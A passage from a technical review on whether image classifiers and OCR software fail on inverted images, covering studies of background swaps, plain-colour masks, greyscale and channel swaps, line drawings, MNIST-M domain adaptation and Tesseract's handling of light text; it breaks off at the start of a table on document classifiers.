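Discarding polarity in the first four layers was slightly better than using ReLU, but discarding it in nine layers was 1.5 points worse. Keeping both polarities with CReLU was better at every depth. The parameters CReLU adds in these versions could account for some of its lead, but a version with CReLU in three layers had an error rate of only 40.45% with fewer parameters than the original network (8.6 million instead of 9.4 million). Polarity therefore seems worth keeping for photographs, and a designer who wants invariance to negatives has to accept some loss of accuracy or let the network learn the invariance from examples. For letters that loss should be much smaller, since inverting a letter does not change which letter it is.

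Other designs copy the retina, where on-centre cells respond to a light spot with darker surroundings and off-centre cells respond to a dark spot with lighter surroundings. *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* builds both pathways into a CNN. Inversion turns light spots into dark ones, so a pattern that excited one pathway now excites the other. As with CReLU, the later layers still have to learn to treat the two pathways' responses alike.

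Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*, instead changed the image before it reached the network. They subtracted blurred versions of each image from the original, leaving positive and negative values near edges and values close to zero in smooth areas. A constant added to every pixel cancels out in the subtraction, so this step removes the brightness shift that inversion causes, except near the image borders. It keeps the sign of the contrast, so an inverted image still produces the opposite values.

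Stracke and colleagues trained five network designs to label each pixel of daytime street scenes, then tested them on scenes at night and in bad weather. Accuracy stayed about the same on daytime scenes, and all three variants of the method improved it on night scenes. Setting up to about 70% of the contrast values to zero did little harm. They did not test inverted images, where the change of sign would remain.

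## How far predictions depend on the background, and on its colour

Inverting an image changes both the object and its background, so a drop in accuracy on inverted images doesn't show which change caused it. Several groups of researchers have changed only the background. Their results depend heavily on whether the new background was another scene or a plain colour.

### Objects moved to other scenes

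In 2020, Xiao and colleagues sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect, fish and vehicle, with 5,045 training and 450 test images in each. They cut out the objects with GrabCut, a program that separates a figure from its surroundings, and pasted them onto other backgrounds. For some background-only tests, they removed the whole rectangle around the object instead. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on a larger set of ordinary photographs from the same nine classes. Random guessing would score 11.1%.

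| Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.3% |
| Unchanged | Scene from another image of the same class | 89.9% |
| Unchanged | Black | 84.1% |
| Unchanged | Scene from a random class | 75.6% |
| Unchanged | Scene from the next class on the list | 71.2% |
| Black silhouette | Unchanged | 55.8% |
| Covered by repeated strips of the background | Unchanged | 43.6% |
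| Covered by a black rectangle | Unchanged | 34.0% |

Accuracy was 14.3 percentage points lower with background scenes from a random class than with scenes from the object's own class. With a black background, it was 5.8 points lower than with a same-class scene and 8.5 points higher than with a random one. Random scenes lower accuracy more because they usually replace a helpful clue with a misleading one, while black only removes the helpful clue.

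The last three rows show how much a network can infer from the surroundings without seeing the object. A black silhouette still shows the object's shape, which probably explains why accuracy was 22 points higher with a silhouette than with a black rectangle. The rectangle's size also gives a little information about the size of the object.

Networks trained on all of ImageNet depended less on the scene than networks trained on only the nine classes. The gap in accuracy between same-class and random-class scenes was 6 to 14 points for five ImageNet networks and 13 to 22 points for five nine-class networks. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Training on the same photographs sorted into 144 narrow classes instead of nine reduced the gap by only 2.3 points. Adding more photographs improved accuracy on every test but did not noticeably narrow the gap.

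### The 87.5% figure

In the study's best-known result, Xiao and colleagues chose backgrounds to cause errors. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. The most effective insect background, for example, made the network answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that weren't insects. When they could choose any of the insect backgrounds for each object, the share rose to about 67%.

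The 87.5% is a worst-case figure, because an object counts as vulnerable if even one of the many backgrounds causes an error. The share can therefore only grow as more backgrounds are added. With randomly chosen scenes, the ResNet-50 in the table was still right about three times out of four. The 87.5% is relevant to anyone worried about deliberate attacks, but it greatly overstates how often an ordinary change of scene causes an error.

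Xiao and colleagues also looked at how a network used the backgrounds of unaltered photographs. A network trained on the smaller set of ordinary photographs needed the background to get about 35% of the test images right, and the original background appeared to mislead it on only about 3%. It is therefore sensible to use the background on pictures like those in the training set. People use context too, especially when an object is blurred. Xiao and colleagues thought networks rely on backgrounds more than people do, but they did not report testing people on the same composites.

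### Training that makes the background uninformative

If networks rely on backgrounds because backgrounds predict labels in the training images, training on images where backgrounds don't predict the label should remove that reliance. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training three ResNet-50s on different versions of the same small dataset: one with ordinary photographs, one with objects pasted onto backgrounds from random classes, and one with objects on a black background.

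| Test images | Trained on ordinary photographs | Trained on random scenes | Trained on black backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 86.0% | 73.2% | 54.6% |
| Objects on same-class scenes | 73.8% | 71.3% | 47.6% |
| Objects on black | 63.2% | 74.9% | 84.2% |
| Objects on random-class scenes | 53.6% | 71.5% | 35.9% |
| Objects on next-class scenes | 48.8% | 71.1% | 33.0% |

The network trained on random scenes scored between 71% and 75% on every background. It did best on black backgrounds, although its training composites used photographic scenes. A plain black background is therefore not hard for a network that has learned to ignore scenes. The network trained only on black backgrounds did worst on scenes, probably because its training never required separating an object from anything around it.

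These results support the narrow-data view, provided that "variety" means images that break the link between background and label. Training on more photographs of the usual kind didn't narrow the gap. Training on random scenes almost closed it, but lowered accuracy by 12.8 points on ordinary photographs, where the scene helps predict the label.

### Backgrounds of increasing distance

A random scene may be closely related to the object or unrelated to it. Bersch and colleagues used the ImageNet-OOC1k benchmark to measure how accuracy changes between those extremes. They tested 35 models, including CNNs from ResNet-34 to ConvNeXt, many vision transformers, and CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and lets information pass between all of them, instead of sliding filters over the image as a CNN does.

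The researchers needed a number for how far apart two classes are. The last layer of an ImageNet classifier holds one list of weights per class, and classes that depend on similar features tend to have similar lists. If u and v are the lists for two classes, their distance is

```
d = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)
```

which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Bersch and colleagues calculated this distance for every pair of classes in ten trained classifiers, put the ten sets of distances on a common scale and averaged them. By this measure the nearest neighbours of "hen" are other birds, and those of "coral reef" are sea creatures.

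They then removed the original object from each of 1,137 photographs, using software to fill the gap and checking the results by eye. For the main experiment, they chose 260 of these empty scenes and pasted in objects from 918 classes at random positions, which gave 953,862 composites. For each scene, they ranked the pasted objects by how far their class was from that of the original object.

Accuracy fell in all 35 models as this distance grew. It dropped by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the 25 nearest ranks to the 25 furthest, with an average drop of 14.5. CLIP showed the same trend, so learning from captions did not remove the dependence on background.

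Bersch and colleagues checked whether something else about the composites could explain the drop. The size, position and shape of the cut-outs varied very little with distance. After adjusting for size, position and differences in difficulty between scenes and between cut-outs, they still found an average drop of 9.9 points. Sharp edges around the pasted objects didn't explain it either. These checks make a pasting artefact an unlikely cause, but they can't rule out that some objects simply look more natural in some scenes.

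The choice of distance measure matters more. Because the measure comes from classifiers, it might partly build in the result it is meant to test. But the models used to build it did not show an unusually large drop, and new distances from three independently trained networks also gave drops, of 8 to 12 points. Distances based on captions, a dictionary-like hierarchy of words or direct visual similarity gave different curves, with accuracy often rising again for the most distant classes. The finding therefore applies to classes that classifiers separate by different features, a narrower group than classes that are "unrelated" in the everyday sense.

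On 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy tended to rise with distance rather than fall. Nature scenes usually caused a fall, while most of the exceptions were places such as rooms and streets. This may be because a room can plausibly hold almost anything, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

### Plain backgrounds and empty scenes

Bersch and colleagues also placed the objects on black, white and noise backgrounds. Accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs and differed little between the three backgrounds. This held across all 35 models. Black and white are at opposite ends of the brightness scale, so their similar results suggest that the exact colour matters little on average.

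The loss of 12 to 16 points reflects more than the missing scene. The cut-outs can have rough or incomplete edges, and a plain surround is unusual in a photograph. Xiao and colleagues included a control that pasted each object back onto a scene of its own class by the same method, but this experiment did not.

Six representative models averaged 13.3% accuracy on scenes with the object missing, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of the wrong answers named one of the 25 classes nearest to the missing object's, compared with 2.9% when the researchers shuffled the labels. Some wrong answers described the picture well, such as "seashore" for an empty beach.

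An older study found much lower accuracy on empty scenes. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, covered the objects in ImageNet photographs with white and tested 32 networks. Accuracy ranged from 0.9% for a ResNet-18 to 5.9% for a much larger network trained on many more images. Part of the difference from 13.3% may arise because the white patch is itself a strange object, whereas Bersch and colleagues filled the gap with plausible scenery. The two studies also used different models and images, so the figures don't show that dependence on backgrounds has grown since 2020.

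Sehwag and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both found that more accurate networks were better at classifying images from the background alone, but also lost less accuracy when the background changed. Both can be true because a better network gets more information from the object as well as the background. When the object is clear, the stronger evidence from it can outweigh a misleading background.

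### Objects found but not named

When a new scene causes an error, the network may have missed the object, or it may have found it and still given the wrong answer. Bersch and colleagues investigated this in the vision transformer ViT-B/16, using 75,000 composites. The model divides an image into 196 patches and keeps a separate summary vector, from which it produces the final label. The researchers also applied the final classifier to every patch, to see which class it predicted for each.

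An error counted as "found but lost" if at least 20 patches predicted the correct object. These errors made up 14.1% of all composites, or about a third of the model's errors. In 98.7% of them, the correct class was among the model's five highest-scoring answers, typically in second place. On average, about 54 patches predicted the correct object in these cases, compared with 142 when the model was clearly right and only 3 or 4 when it failed to detect the object. In the last layer, the patches moved further towards the correct class while the summary moved away from it.

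An average object covered only about a tenth of the image, or some 20 patches, so many of the 142 patches must have received their evidence from elsewhere in the picture, and their results are not independent. "Detected locally" therefore means that evidence of the object was present in part of the patch grid, not that the evidence in each patch came from within its own borders.

To test whether the correct answer could be recovered, the researchers swapped the model's top two answers when the scores were close, the classes were fairly distant, and the patches classified as the runner-up formed a tighter cluster. This corrected 4,277 of the found-but-lost errors and 428 others, but made 456 correct answers wrong. The net gain of 5.7 percentage points is an optimistic estimate, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same images. With the same rule, four other transformers gained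 only 0.9 to 1.9 points.

However, found-but-lost errors do not explain most of the fall with distance. Their share changed only modestly as backgrounds became less related, and in most of the extra errors, few patches yielded the object's label. The result still matters for interpreting low scores, because a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model failed to register the shape. The same was true of the network that sorted negative digits correctly but gave them shifted labels. Bersch and colleagues examined only transformers in this way, so it is unknown whether CNNs make the same kind of error.

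### When a uniform colour does matter

Other experiments seem to contradict the small difference between black and white. Sehwag and colleagues replaced backgrounds with white or with textures on two further photograph collections:

| Images | Original background | White | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC12 | 95% | 75% | 46% |
| Caltech101 | 94% | 85% | 74% |

White backgrounds reduced accuracy by 20 points on one collection and 9 on the other. But on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 had similar losses with green, yellow, grey or random noise behind the objects. These results agree with those of Bersch and colleagues. Removing the scene reduces accuracy, while the choice of plain colour makes little difference on average. Textures reduced accuracy more than white did, perhaps because they add patterns that a network can process as part of an object.

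The clearest effects of colour come from experiments that cover parts of an image. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) showed that black and grey are not neutral, although researchers often assume they are when they cover parts to find out which ones a network relies on. When random squares of 16 × 16 pixels were blacked out, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", whatever the picture showed, and it classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle. Once the squares covered a quarter of the image, most of the network's changed predictions had little to do with its original ones.

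Scattered black squares look like a crossword, which suggests that their arrangement matters at least as much as their colour. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared black with a grey equal to the average ImageNet colour. Standardisation turns this grey into zero, the centre of the range the network normally receives. They also tried layer masking, which hides the covered area from every layer and fills the border of the gap with neighbouring values so that filters don't respond to a false edge. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy averaged over all amounts of covering, from none to the whole image.

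| What the researchers covered, and in what order | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patches, at random | 18.1% | 24.0% | 57.7% |
| Square patches, most important first | 34.0% | 37.4% | 48.4% |
| Irregular segments, at random | 39.5% | 46.3% | 55.1% |

Changing black to grey gained 3 to 7 points. With random squares, layer masking gained another 34 points. Black squares did less harm when they covered the most important parts first, because those parts tend to lie together and the squares then form a blob instead of a grid. Most of the damage from random squares must therefore come from the pattern of false edges, and less from the colour itself.

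When Balasubramanian and Feizi covered the entire object with a black mask, the network often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse. The mask had the prairie grouse's outline and the black grouse's colour, so the network treated it as an object. The same effect can also help classification. A black patch in the shape of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses, and accuracy fell less than it did with layer masking.

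Three differences reconcile these results with the small effect of black and white in ImageNet-OOC1k.

- A plain background surrounds the object and leaves it whole. Scattered patches cut it up and create a grid of new edges.
- Black in the place of the object can look like the object's own colour. Behind the object, it usually can't.
- Bersch and colleagues reported averages over many classes. A black background could hurt dark objects and help light ones, and the average would hide both.

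Training can also change how a network responds to a fill colour. After Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out, its answers changed much less when they covered parts of a test image. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 trained with augmentations that include grey areas handled grey patches well, though it still used the mask's shape as a clue.

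### The colour of the object itself

Changing an object's own colours can reduce accuracy far more than changing a plain background. Singh and colleagues found large losses on flowers and birds when they swapped colour channels. They also converted test photographs to greyscale, which removes colour but largely preserves the pattern of light and dark, so most edges keep their polarity. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on the original photographs, then on the greyscale versions.

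| Dataset | Trained from random weights | Trained on ImageNet first | Trained with colour changes and channel swaps, then ordinary colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (10 everyday classes) | 70.3% → 64.1% | 88.1% → 80.6% | 87.2% → 84.0% |
| Oxford Pets (37 breeds) | 68.6% → 47.8% | 88.5% → 72.1% | 87.2% → 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 59.1% → 29.9% | 61.4% → 34.1% | 60.2% → 37.8% |
| CUB-200 (200 bird species) | 61.4% → 12.4% | 77.4% → 31.0% | 71.5% → 45.4% |
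| Oxford Flowers (102 species) | 92.0% → 16.9% | 97.4% → 64.8% | 97.2% → 85.4% |

The loss ranged from 6 points on everyday classes to 75 on flowers, with the same architecture and kind of training. Singh and colleagues found similar differences between datasets with three other CNN designs, and concluded that dependence on colour is tied more to the task than to the architecture. They changed the whole photograph, so some of the loss could come from the background. But the largest losses were on birds and flowers, where the object's colour helps identify the species, so the objects probably account for much of the loss.

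The last column also shows that the benefits of colour training can be specific to the colour change used in training. After training with channel swaps, the bird network did almost as well on swapped colours as on ordinary ones, but it scored only 45.4% on greyscale.

The distance between pixel values is a poor guide to such losses. Greyscale conversion was a smaller change than either channel swaps or inversion by the divergence that Singh and colleagues used, yet it lowered the score on flowers by 75 points. The divergence also depends only on how often each value occurs, not on where. If half of an image has the value 0.2 and the other half 0.8, the divergence between the image and its negative is zero, although inversion reverses the contrast at the edge between the halves.

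### Why black and white backgrounds don't test inversion

It would be easy to read the small difference between black and white backgrounds as evidence that modern networks can handle inversion. The arithmetic shows why it isn't. Let m be 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, o the value of an object pixel, and c the value of a plain background. Then

```
image     =  m·o        +  (1 − m)·c
negative  =  m·(1 − o)  +  (1 − m)·(1 − c)
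```

Replacing a black background with a white one changes c from 0 to 1 but does not change o. Inversion changes both. The table uses the example of an object with a dark body (0.3) and a lighter marking (0.6).

| Image | Body | Marking | Background | Step from background to body | Step from body to marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object on black | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Same object on white | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
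| Negative of the object on black | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Moving the object from a black background to a white one reverses the contrast at its outer edge, since every shade between pure black and pure white is lighter than one background and darker than the other. The similar accuracies on the two backgrounds therefore suggest that the polarity of an object's outer edge usually matters little in colour photographs. But the object's colours, shading, texture and inner edges stay the same, and these may be enough to identify it. Inversion reverses them as well. The greyscale and channel-swap results show how much accuracy a CNN can lose when only the colours change.

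None of these background studies tested inverted objects. To separate the effect of inverting the object from that of the background colour, an experimenter would have to show each object in its ordinary and inverted forms on both black and white backgrounds. The two images on each background would then differ only in whether the object was inverted.

A flat-coloured letter has little besides its outer edge to identify it, so a contrast reversal that makes little difference for a photographed bird could matter a great deal for an "R".

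## Whether the failure appears in line drawings, digits and printed characters

Line drawings, digits and printed characters are mostly strokes on a background, with little shading or texture to help identify them. Unlike solid shapes, strokes can also be so thin that one filter covers both sides at once, which changes the effect of inversion.

The table shows how two filters respond to a row of five pixels that crosses a line one pixel wide. It gives the output after ReLU at the three middle positions. The first filter, (−1, 0, 1), detects edges, and the second, (−1, 2, −1), responds most strongly to a light line on a dark background. The weights of each filter add up to zero, so the overall brightness has no effect.

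| Row of pixels | Edge filter (−1, 0, 1) | Line filter (−1, 2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Dark line on white: 1 1 0 1 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Its negative: 0 0 1 0 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |

A thin line has an edge of each polarity, so the edge filter gives the same response to both rows, shifted two pixels left in the negative. Pooling can absorb part of this shift. The line filter's output changes more, from two weak responses beside the line to one strong response on it. The effect of inverting a thin stroke therefore depends on which filters a network has learned. MNIST strokes are usually more than one pixel wide, and CNNs trained on ordinary digits misread most inverted ones, so edge filters alone evidently don't prevent the failure.

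### Outlines and silhouettes of objects

CNNs trained on photographs can fail on line drawings even without inversion. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested AlexNet and VGG-19 on 40 black outlines on white, half of animals and half of man-made objects. People named all of them correctly. Neither network ranked the correct name first for any outline, and VGG-19 ranked it in the top five for only two outlines and AlexNet for only one.

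The table compares VGG-19's results on the outlines with those on two other kinds of image. The rank is the average position of the correct class in the network's ordered list of 1,000 classes, and a random order would give a rank of about 500.

| Images | Correct first answer | Correct name in top five | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes filled with another object's texture | 5 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 209 |
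| Photographs of glass figurines | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 163 |
| Black outlines on white | 0 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 328 |

Baker and colleagues also point out that VGG-19 gave the correct name a probability below 0.1%, the level of random guessing, for 28 of the 40 outlines. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a network that puts most of its probability on a few classes will leave nearly all the others below 0.1%, whether or not it has detected anything of the shape. A better check compared the correct name's probability with the average for the other 19 animals or objects in the test. The correct name scored below that average for 8 of the 20 animals and 10 of the 20 objects, which is no better than chance.

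VGG-19 gave "envelope" as its first or second answer for 14 outlines. Baker and colleagues think this is because photographs of envelopes also show white areas with thin dark marks. The background colour may therefore have contributed to these errors, although they did not repeat the test with white lines on black.

The networks did better on silhouettes and named some of them correctly. Baker and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks classified about 40% of silhouettes correctly. *MindSet* also notes that networks have less trouble with silhouettes than with line drawings, and that they need training on line drawings to recognise them as well as people do. A silhouette has a single edge between two large areas, much like an object in front of a plain wall, whereas an outline has white on both sides of the line.

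In a final experiment, Baker and colleagues rearranged the parts of shapes but kept the local pieces of contour. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When the contour was instead changed slightly along its length, people had no difficulty but the networks got no answers right. This agrees with the later finding by Burgert and colleagues that a ResNet-50 relied mainly on small pieces of outline. Inverting an image reverses the polarity of all these pieces.

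These results make polarity tests on drawings hard to design. A network that gets every black-on-white outline wrong has no accuracy to lose when the outlines are inverted, so an unchanged score would not show that it can handle both polarities. *MindSet* draws white lines on black by default, while Baker and colleagues used black lines on white, so a difference in scores between the two sets could come from the polarity or from the drawings themselves.

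### Networks with fixed edge filters

Building edge filters into the first layer and keeping them fixed during training can improve recognition of drawings. Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2021), in *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation*, did this with Gabor filters, which respond to stripes or edges of a particular width and orientation, much as cells in the visual cortex do. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10G, a new image set that includes line drawings and silhouettes of the CIFAR-10 classes. Accuracy was around 20% to 35% higher than with standard networks. Because this overall gain is not broken down into dark drawings on light backgrounds and light drawings on dark ones, we can't tell from it whether the filters reduced the dependence on polarity.

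More recently, Kang, Baek and Paik found a similar advantage when they replaced the first layer of an AlexNet with fixed Gabor filters (described in Freeman, 2026, *Making neural networks more neural*). They used PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. After training on photographs, their network recognised sketches well without further training, while conventional networks did poorly. Filters that started as Gabor filters but could change during training also did worse than fixed ones. This supports the idea that training on photographs can fit the first layer too closely to photographs.

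Using fixed Gabor filters doesn't remove the dependence on polarity, because their response to an edge still changes sign when the image is inverted. Freeman suggests adding separate on- and off-pathways to such a network, but Kang's group had not done so.

### Digits that invert the picture behind them

MNIST-M, a variant of MNIST, combines changes of background and polarity in a single image. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) describes how to make it by blending MNIST digits with random patches from BSDS500, a collection of colour photographs. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) gives the formula, which applies to every pixel and colour channel:

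```
output = | digit − background patch |
```

With both images on a scale from 0 to 1, as *Learning to adapt class-specific features across domains for semantic segmentation* (2020) specifies, the digit has the value 1 inside a stroke and 0 outside it. If the patch has a value of 0.8 at some pixel, the result there depends on whether a stroke covers it:

```
no stroke:   |0 − 0.8| = 0.8
stroke:      |1 − 0.8| = 0.2
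```

Inside the stroke, the formula replaces the patch value b with 1 − b, so the stroke is a negative of the photograph behind it. The table shows the result for five patch values, including at the blurred edge of a stroke, where the digit's own value is about 0.5.

| Patch value | Outside the stroke | At the blurred edge | Inside the stroke | Step from background to stroke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
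| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | +1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

A black patch leaves the MNIST digit unchanged, and a white patch produces its exact negative. On a photograph, the polarity can change along a single stroke, for example where a "7" crosses from bright sky to dark trees. On middle grey, the inside of the stroke matches the background, but its blurred edge becomes a thin black outline.

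The polarity can also differ between colour channels. An orange patch pixel of (0.9, 0.6, 0.1) becomes (0.1, 0.4, 0.9) under a stroke, which is darker in red and green but lighter in blue. For a network trained on light strokes on black, the images therefore combine reversed polarity, weaker contrast, colour and background texture.

### What domain adaptation recovered on MNIST-M

MNIST-M has 59,001 training images and 9,001 test images, according to *Multiple Source Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2017). *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* reports how a small CNN modelled on LeNet-5 performed on MNIST-M after four kinds of training.

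| Training | Accuracy on MNIST-M |
|---|---|
| Labelled MNIST digits only | 52.25% |
| The same, plus subspace alignment | 56.90% |
| Labelled MNIST and unlabelled MNIST-M, with domain-adversarial training | 76.66% |
| Labelled MNIST-M digits | 95.96% |

The network trained only on MNIST misread almost half of the MNIST-M digits. The paper says people find MNIST-M only slightly harder than MNIST, but gives no human score. The last row is better evidence that the digits remain readable, because the same kind of network reached almost 96% accuracy after training on labelled MNIST-M examples.

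The 52.25% figure is higher than most published scores on plain negatives of MNIST digits. This doesn't show that photographic backgrounds are easier, because the networks and image preparation differ, and digits on dark patches still look much like ordinary MNIST digits. Accuracy at each level of patch brightness would show how much of the loss comes from reversed polarity, but the published figure is an average over all patches.

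Subspace alignment and domain-adversarial training are two forms of domain adaptation, which adjusts a model to a new kind of image. Here the adaptation was unsupervised, meaning that the new images had no labels. Subspace alignment matches the main directions of variation in the features of the two datasets, and helped only a little. Domain-adversarial training changes how the network learns its features:

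1. Convolutional layers turn each image into a list of features.
2. One set of layers learns to name the digit from these features, using the labelled MNIST images.
3. Another set, the domain classifier, uses the same features to learn whether an image came from MNIST or MNIST-M.
4. A "gradient reversal layer" sits between the features and the domain classifier. It passes the features on unchanged, but flips the sign of the training signal on its way back. The convolutional layers therefore change in whatever way makes the two datasets harder to tell apart.

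Each batch of 128 images contained equal numbers from the two datasets. If the method works, the remaining features identify the digit but not its background. Accuracy rose by 24.4 percentage points, about 56% of the 43.7-point gap between training on MNIST and training on labelled MNIST-M. (The paper's table lists 52.9%, which doesn't match its accuracies.) The network still misread almost a quarter of the digits, so matching the two sets of features did not replace labelled examples. The gain also doesn't show whether the network adapted mainly to polarity, colour or texture.

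*Associative Domain Adaptation* (2017) randomly inverted the MNIST training images because they were always white on black, unlike MNIST-M. It used no augmentation in its other tests. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Similarity Learning* (2017) describes the same step. A high score on MNIST-M after such training may be partly due to the inverted digits, not just the adaptation method.

The similarity-learning paper also explains why a method called PixelDA did extremely well on MNIST-M. PixelDA learns to change images from one dataset, pixel by pixel, so that they look like images from another, and MNIST-M was itself made with a pixel-by-pixel formula. According to the paper, more complex differences between datasets don't work this way. A coloured form or a photographed sign, for example, may also have different fonts, lighting and layout.

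### Digits and letters in computer fonts

Printed characters have an advantage over handwriting for researchers because a program can generate labelled examples in any colours. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* uses about 500,000 generated images of numbers in Windows fonts. The images vary in stroke colour, background colour, position, orientation and blur to imitate the street numbers in SVHN.

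A CNN trained on these generated numbers scored 86.74% on real street numbers, compared with 92.20% for one trained on labelled street numbers. Adding unlabelled street numbers through domain-adversarial training raised the score to 91.09%. A network trained only on MNIST scored about 25%, and adaptation did not improve it. The generated numbers must have supplied much of the variety that MNIST lacks. But colour was only one of several things that varied, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from polarity.

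Training on both polarities does not prepare a network for every kind of digit. A network trained on street numbers, which include dark and light digits, scored only 54.90% on ordinary MNIST digits. Adaptation raised this to 73.85%, still far below the 99.42% of a network trained on MNIST. A network that handles inversion well can still fail on handwriting because its shapes differ from those of printed numbers.

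Hosseini and colleagues used the notMNIST letters, which are also close to printed text, to train a CNN to ignore polarity. They drew 60,000 images at random from a collection of more than 500,000 for training and validation. However, results on isolated letters are weak evidence of how a complete OCR program handles lines of text.

### Tesseract and light text

Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR program, seems to have become less reliable on light text when its developers introduced a neural network in version 4. Its documentation says that versions up to 3.05 handled inverted images without problems, but tells users of version 4 to supply dark text on a light background.

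The older engine split words into characters and then classified each one by its shape. It worked from outlines, and the way they were nested could reveal light letters inside a dark box. Once the engine had identified which areas were letters, their colour no longer mattered.

Version 4 introduced a recogniser based on long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of neural network that processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. The recogniser reads an image of a whole line of text without first cutting it into characters. It has a convolutional layer near its input, followed by LSTM layers, so it is not a pure CNN. Its errors on light text are therefore not direct evidence about the image classifiers in the experiments above, although they may have a similar cause if its training text was mostly dark on light.

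The LSTM recogniser also has a safeguard. If its confidence in its reading of a line is low, it inverts the line, reads it again and keeps the second result if that looks better. Version 5 added a setting for this confidence threshold.

This safeguard can fail in at least two ways. If the network assigns high confidence to a wrong reading, the program may never try the inverted line. The program also can't invert a line that it missed when dividing up the page.

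Zdenko Podobny (2020), a maintainer of Tesseract, wrote in the mailing list discussion *Guidance for not recognized text* that the project's method for inverted images was "not reliable" from version 4 onwards. He was unsure whether the problem affected only the LSTM engine.

### Conflicting reports from users

Some reports fit the documentation well. Varns (2020), in *Tesseract Foreground/background color*, found that Tesseract misread white text on red but read it perfectly after he inverted the image to black on cyan. But a user in *How to extract text for processing by tesseract v4?* (2019) found that inverting white text on red did not help, although it helped with some other images.

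A difference in contrast can't explain why inversion worked for Varns. A common formula for turning colour into grey adds 0.299 of the red value, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue:

```
white on red:    text 255,  background  76   →  difference +179
black on cyan:   text   0,  background 179   →  difference −179
```

Both versions have equally strong contrast and differ only in its direction, so polarity is the likely reason for his result. The 2019 failure must have had another cause, perhaps the size of the text or the way the program divided up the image.

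Other users had the opposite experience. In *how to tell tesseract the character is white not black*, wh cc (2017) reported that Tesseract had read a short piece of white text as "lLDIII". Someone who tried the image with an early test version of Tesseract 4 and its LSTM engine got good results, so the new engine could read at least some light text. In *pytesseract OCR*, a user who was getting more than 99% of sentences right found that changing black text on white to white on black sometimes fixed the rest. Many of those failures involved a drawing in the left margin, so inversion may have helped by changing how Tesseract separated the text from the drawing.

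The advice to supply dark text has lasted beyond version 4. In *Trouble extracting date and time from image* (2025), users still recommended black text on a white background.

Makers of commercial OCR software give similar advice. Accusoft's documentation page *Invert* states that recognition needs dark characters on a pale background. Aspose's *Color inversion* says that accuracy "may suffer" on light text and can improve greatly if the image is inverted. Neither company gives figures.

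The evidence on Tesseract and these commercial programs consists of documentation and individual reports, not accuracy measurements. It makes a weakness on light text credible, especially since several developers warn of it independently, but it can't show how common the errors are. People also tend to ask for help when a program fails, so a mailing list will contain few reports of light text that caused no trouble. Measuring the weakness would require testing the same text in both polarities, with the same fonts, sizes and contrast.

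An image that mixes dark and light text is harder to correct than a fully inverted one. Chris (2021), in *Improve text extraction when some text is inverted*, used Tesseract 4.1.1 on scanned forms and got promising results except where the text was white on black. Inverting the whole form would have moved the problem to the dark text. Another user recommended a test version of Tesseract 5, which he believed changed the handling of inverted text in several ways. But even a program that inverts one line at a time has trouble if a line contains both dark and light words, because some of the words will be in the less familiar polarity whether or not the line is inverted.

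## Whether the failure appears in whole documents, screens and vision-language models

Besides reading characters, software that handles whole pages may sort them by type, find headings and tables, or answer questions about them. Unfamiliar colours could cause errors in any of these tasks. Few researchers have tested this by showing a system the same page in two colour schemes. Most have changed something else, such as the source of the documents or the sharpness of the image, so their results are only indirect evidence about the effect of colour.

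### Classifiers trained on old scans

In 2022, the standard test for document classifiers was RVL-CDIP, a collection of greyscale scans in 16 categories such as invoice, letter and résumé. Its 320,000 training pages and 40,000 test pages became public through lawsuits against tobacco companies, and none dates from after 2006. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers*, Larson, Lim and colleagues (2022) used documents from other sources to test six models trained on RVL-CDIP.

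Their main test set, RVL-CDIP-N, has 1,002 pages from 12 of the 16 categories. Most of these pages were created digitally and never scanned. Many are much more recent than the originals, and almost none concern tobacco. The table gives accuracy on the old pages, the new pages, and the new pages with artificial scanner noise.

| Model | RVL-CDIP | RVL-CDIP-N | RVL-CDIP-N with scanner noise |
|---|---|---|---|
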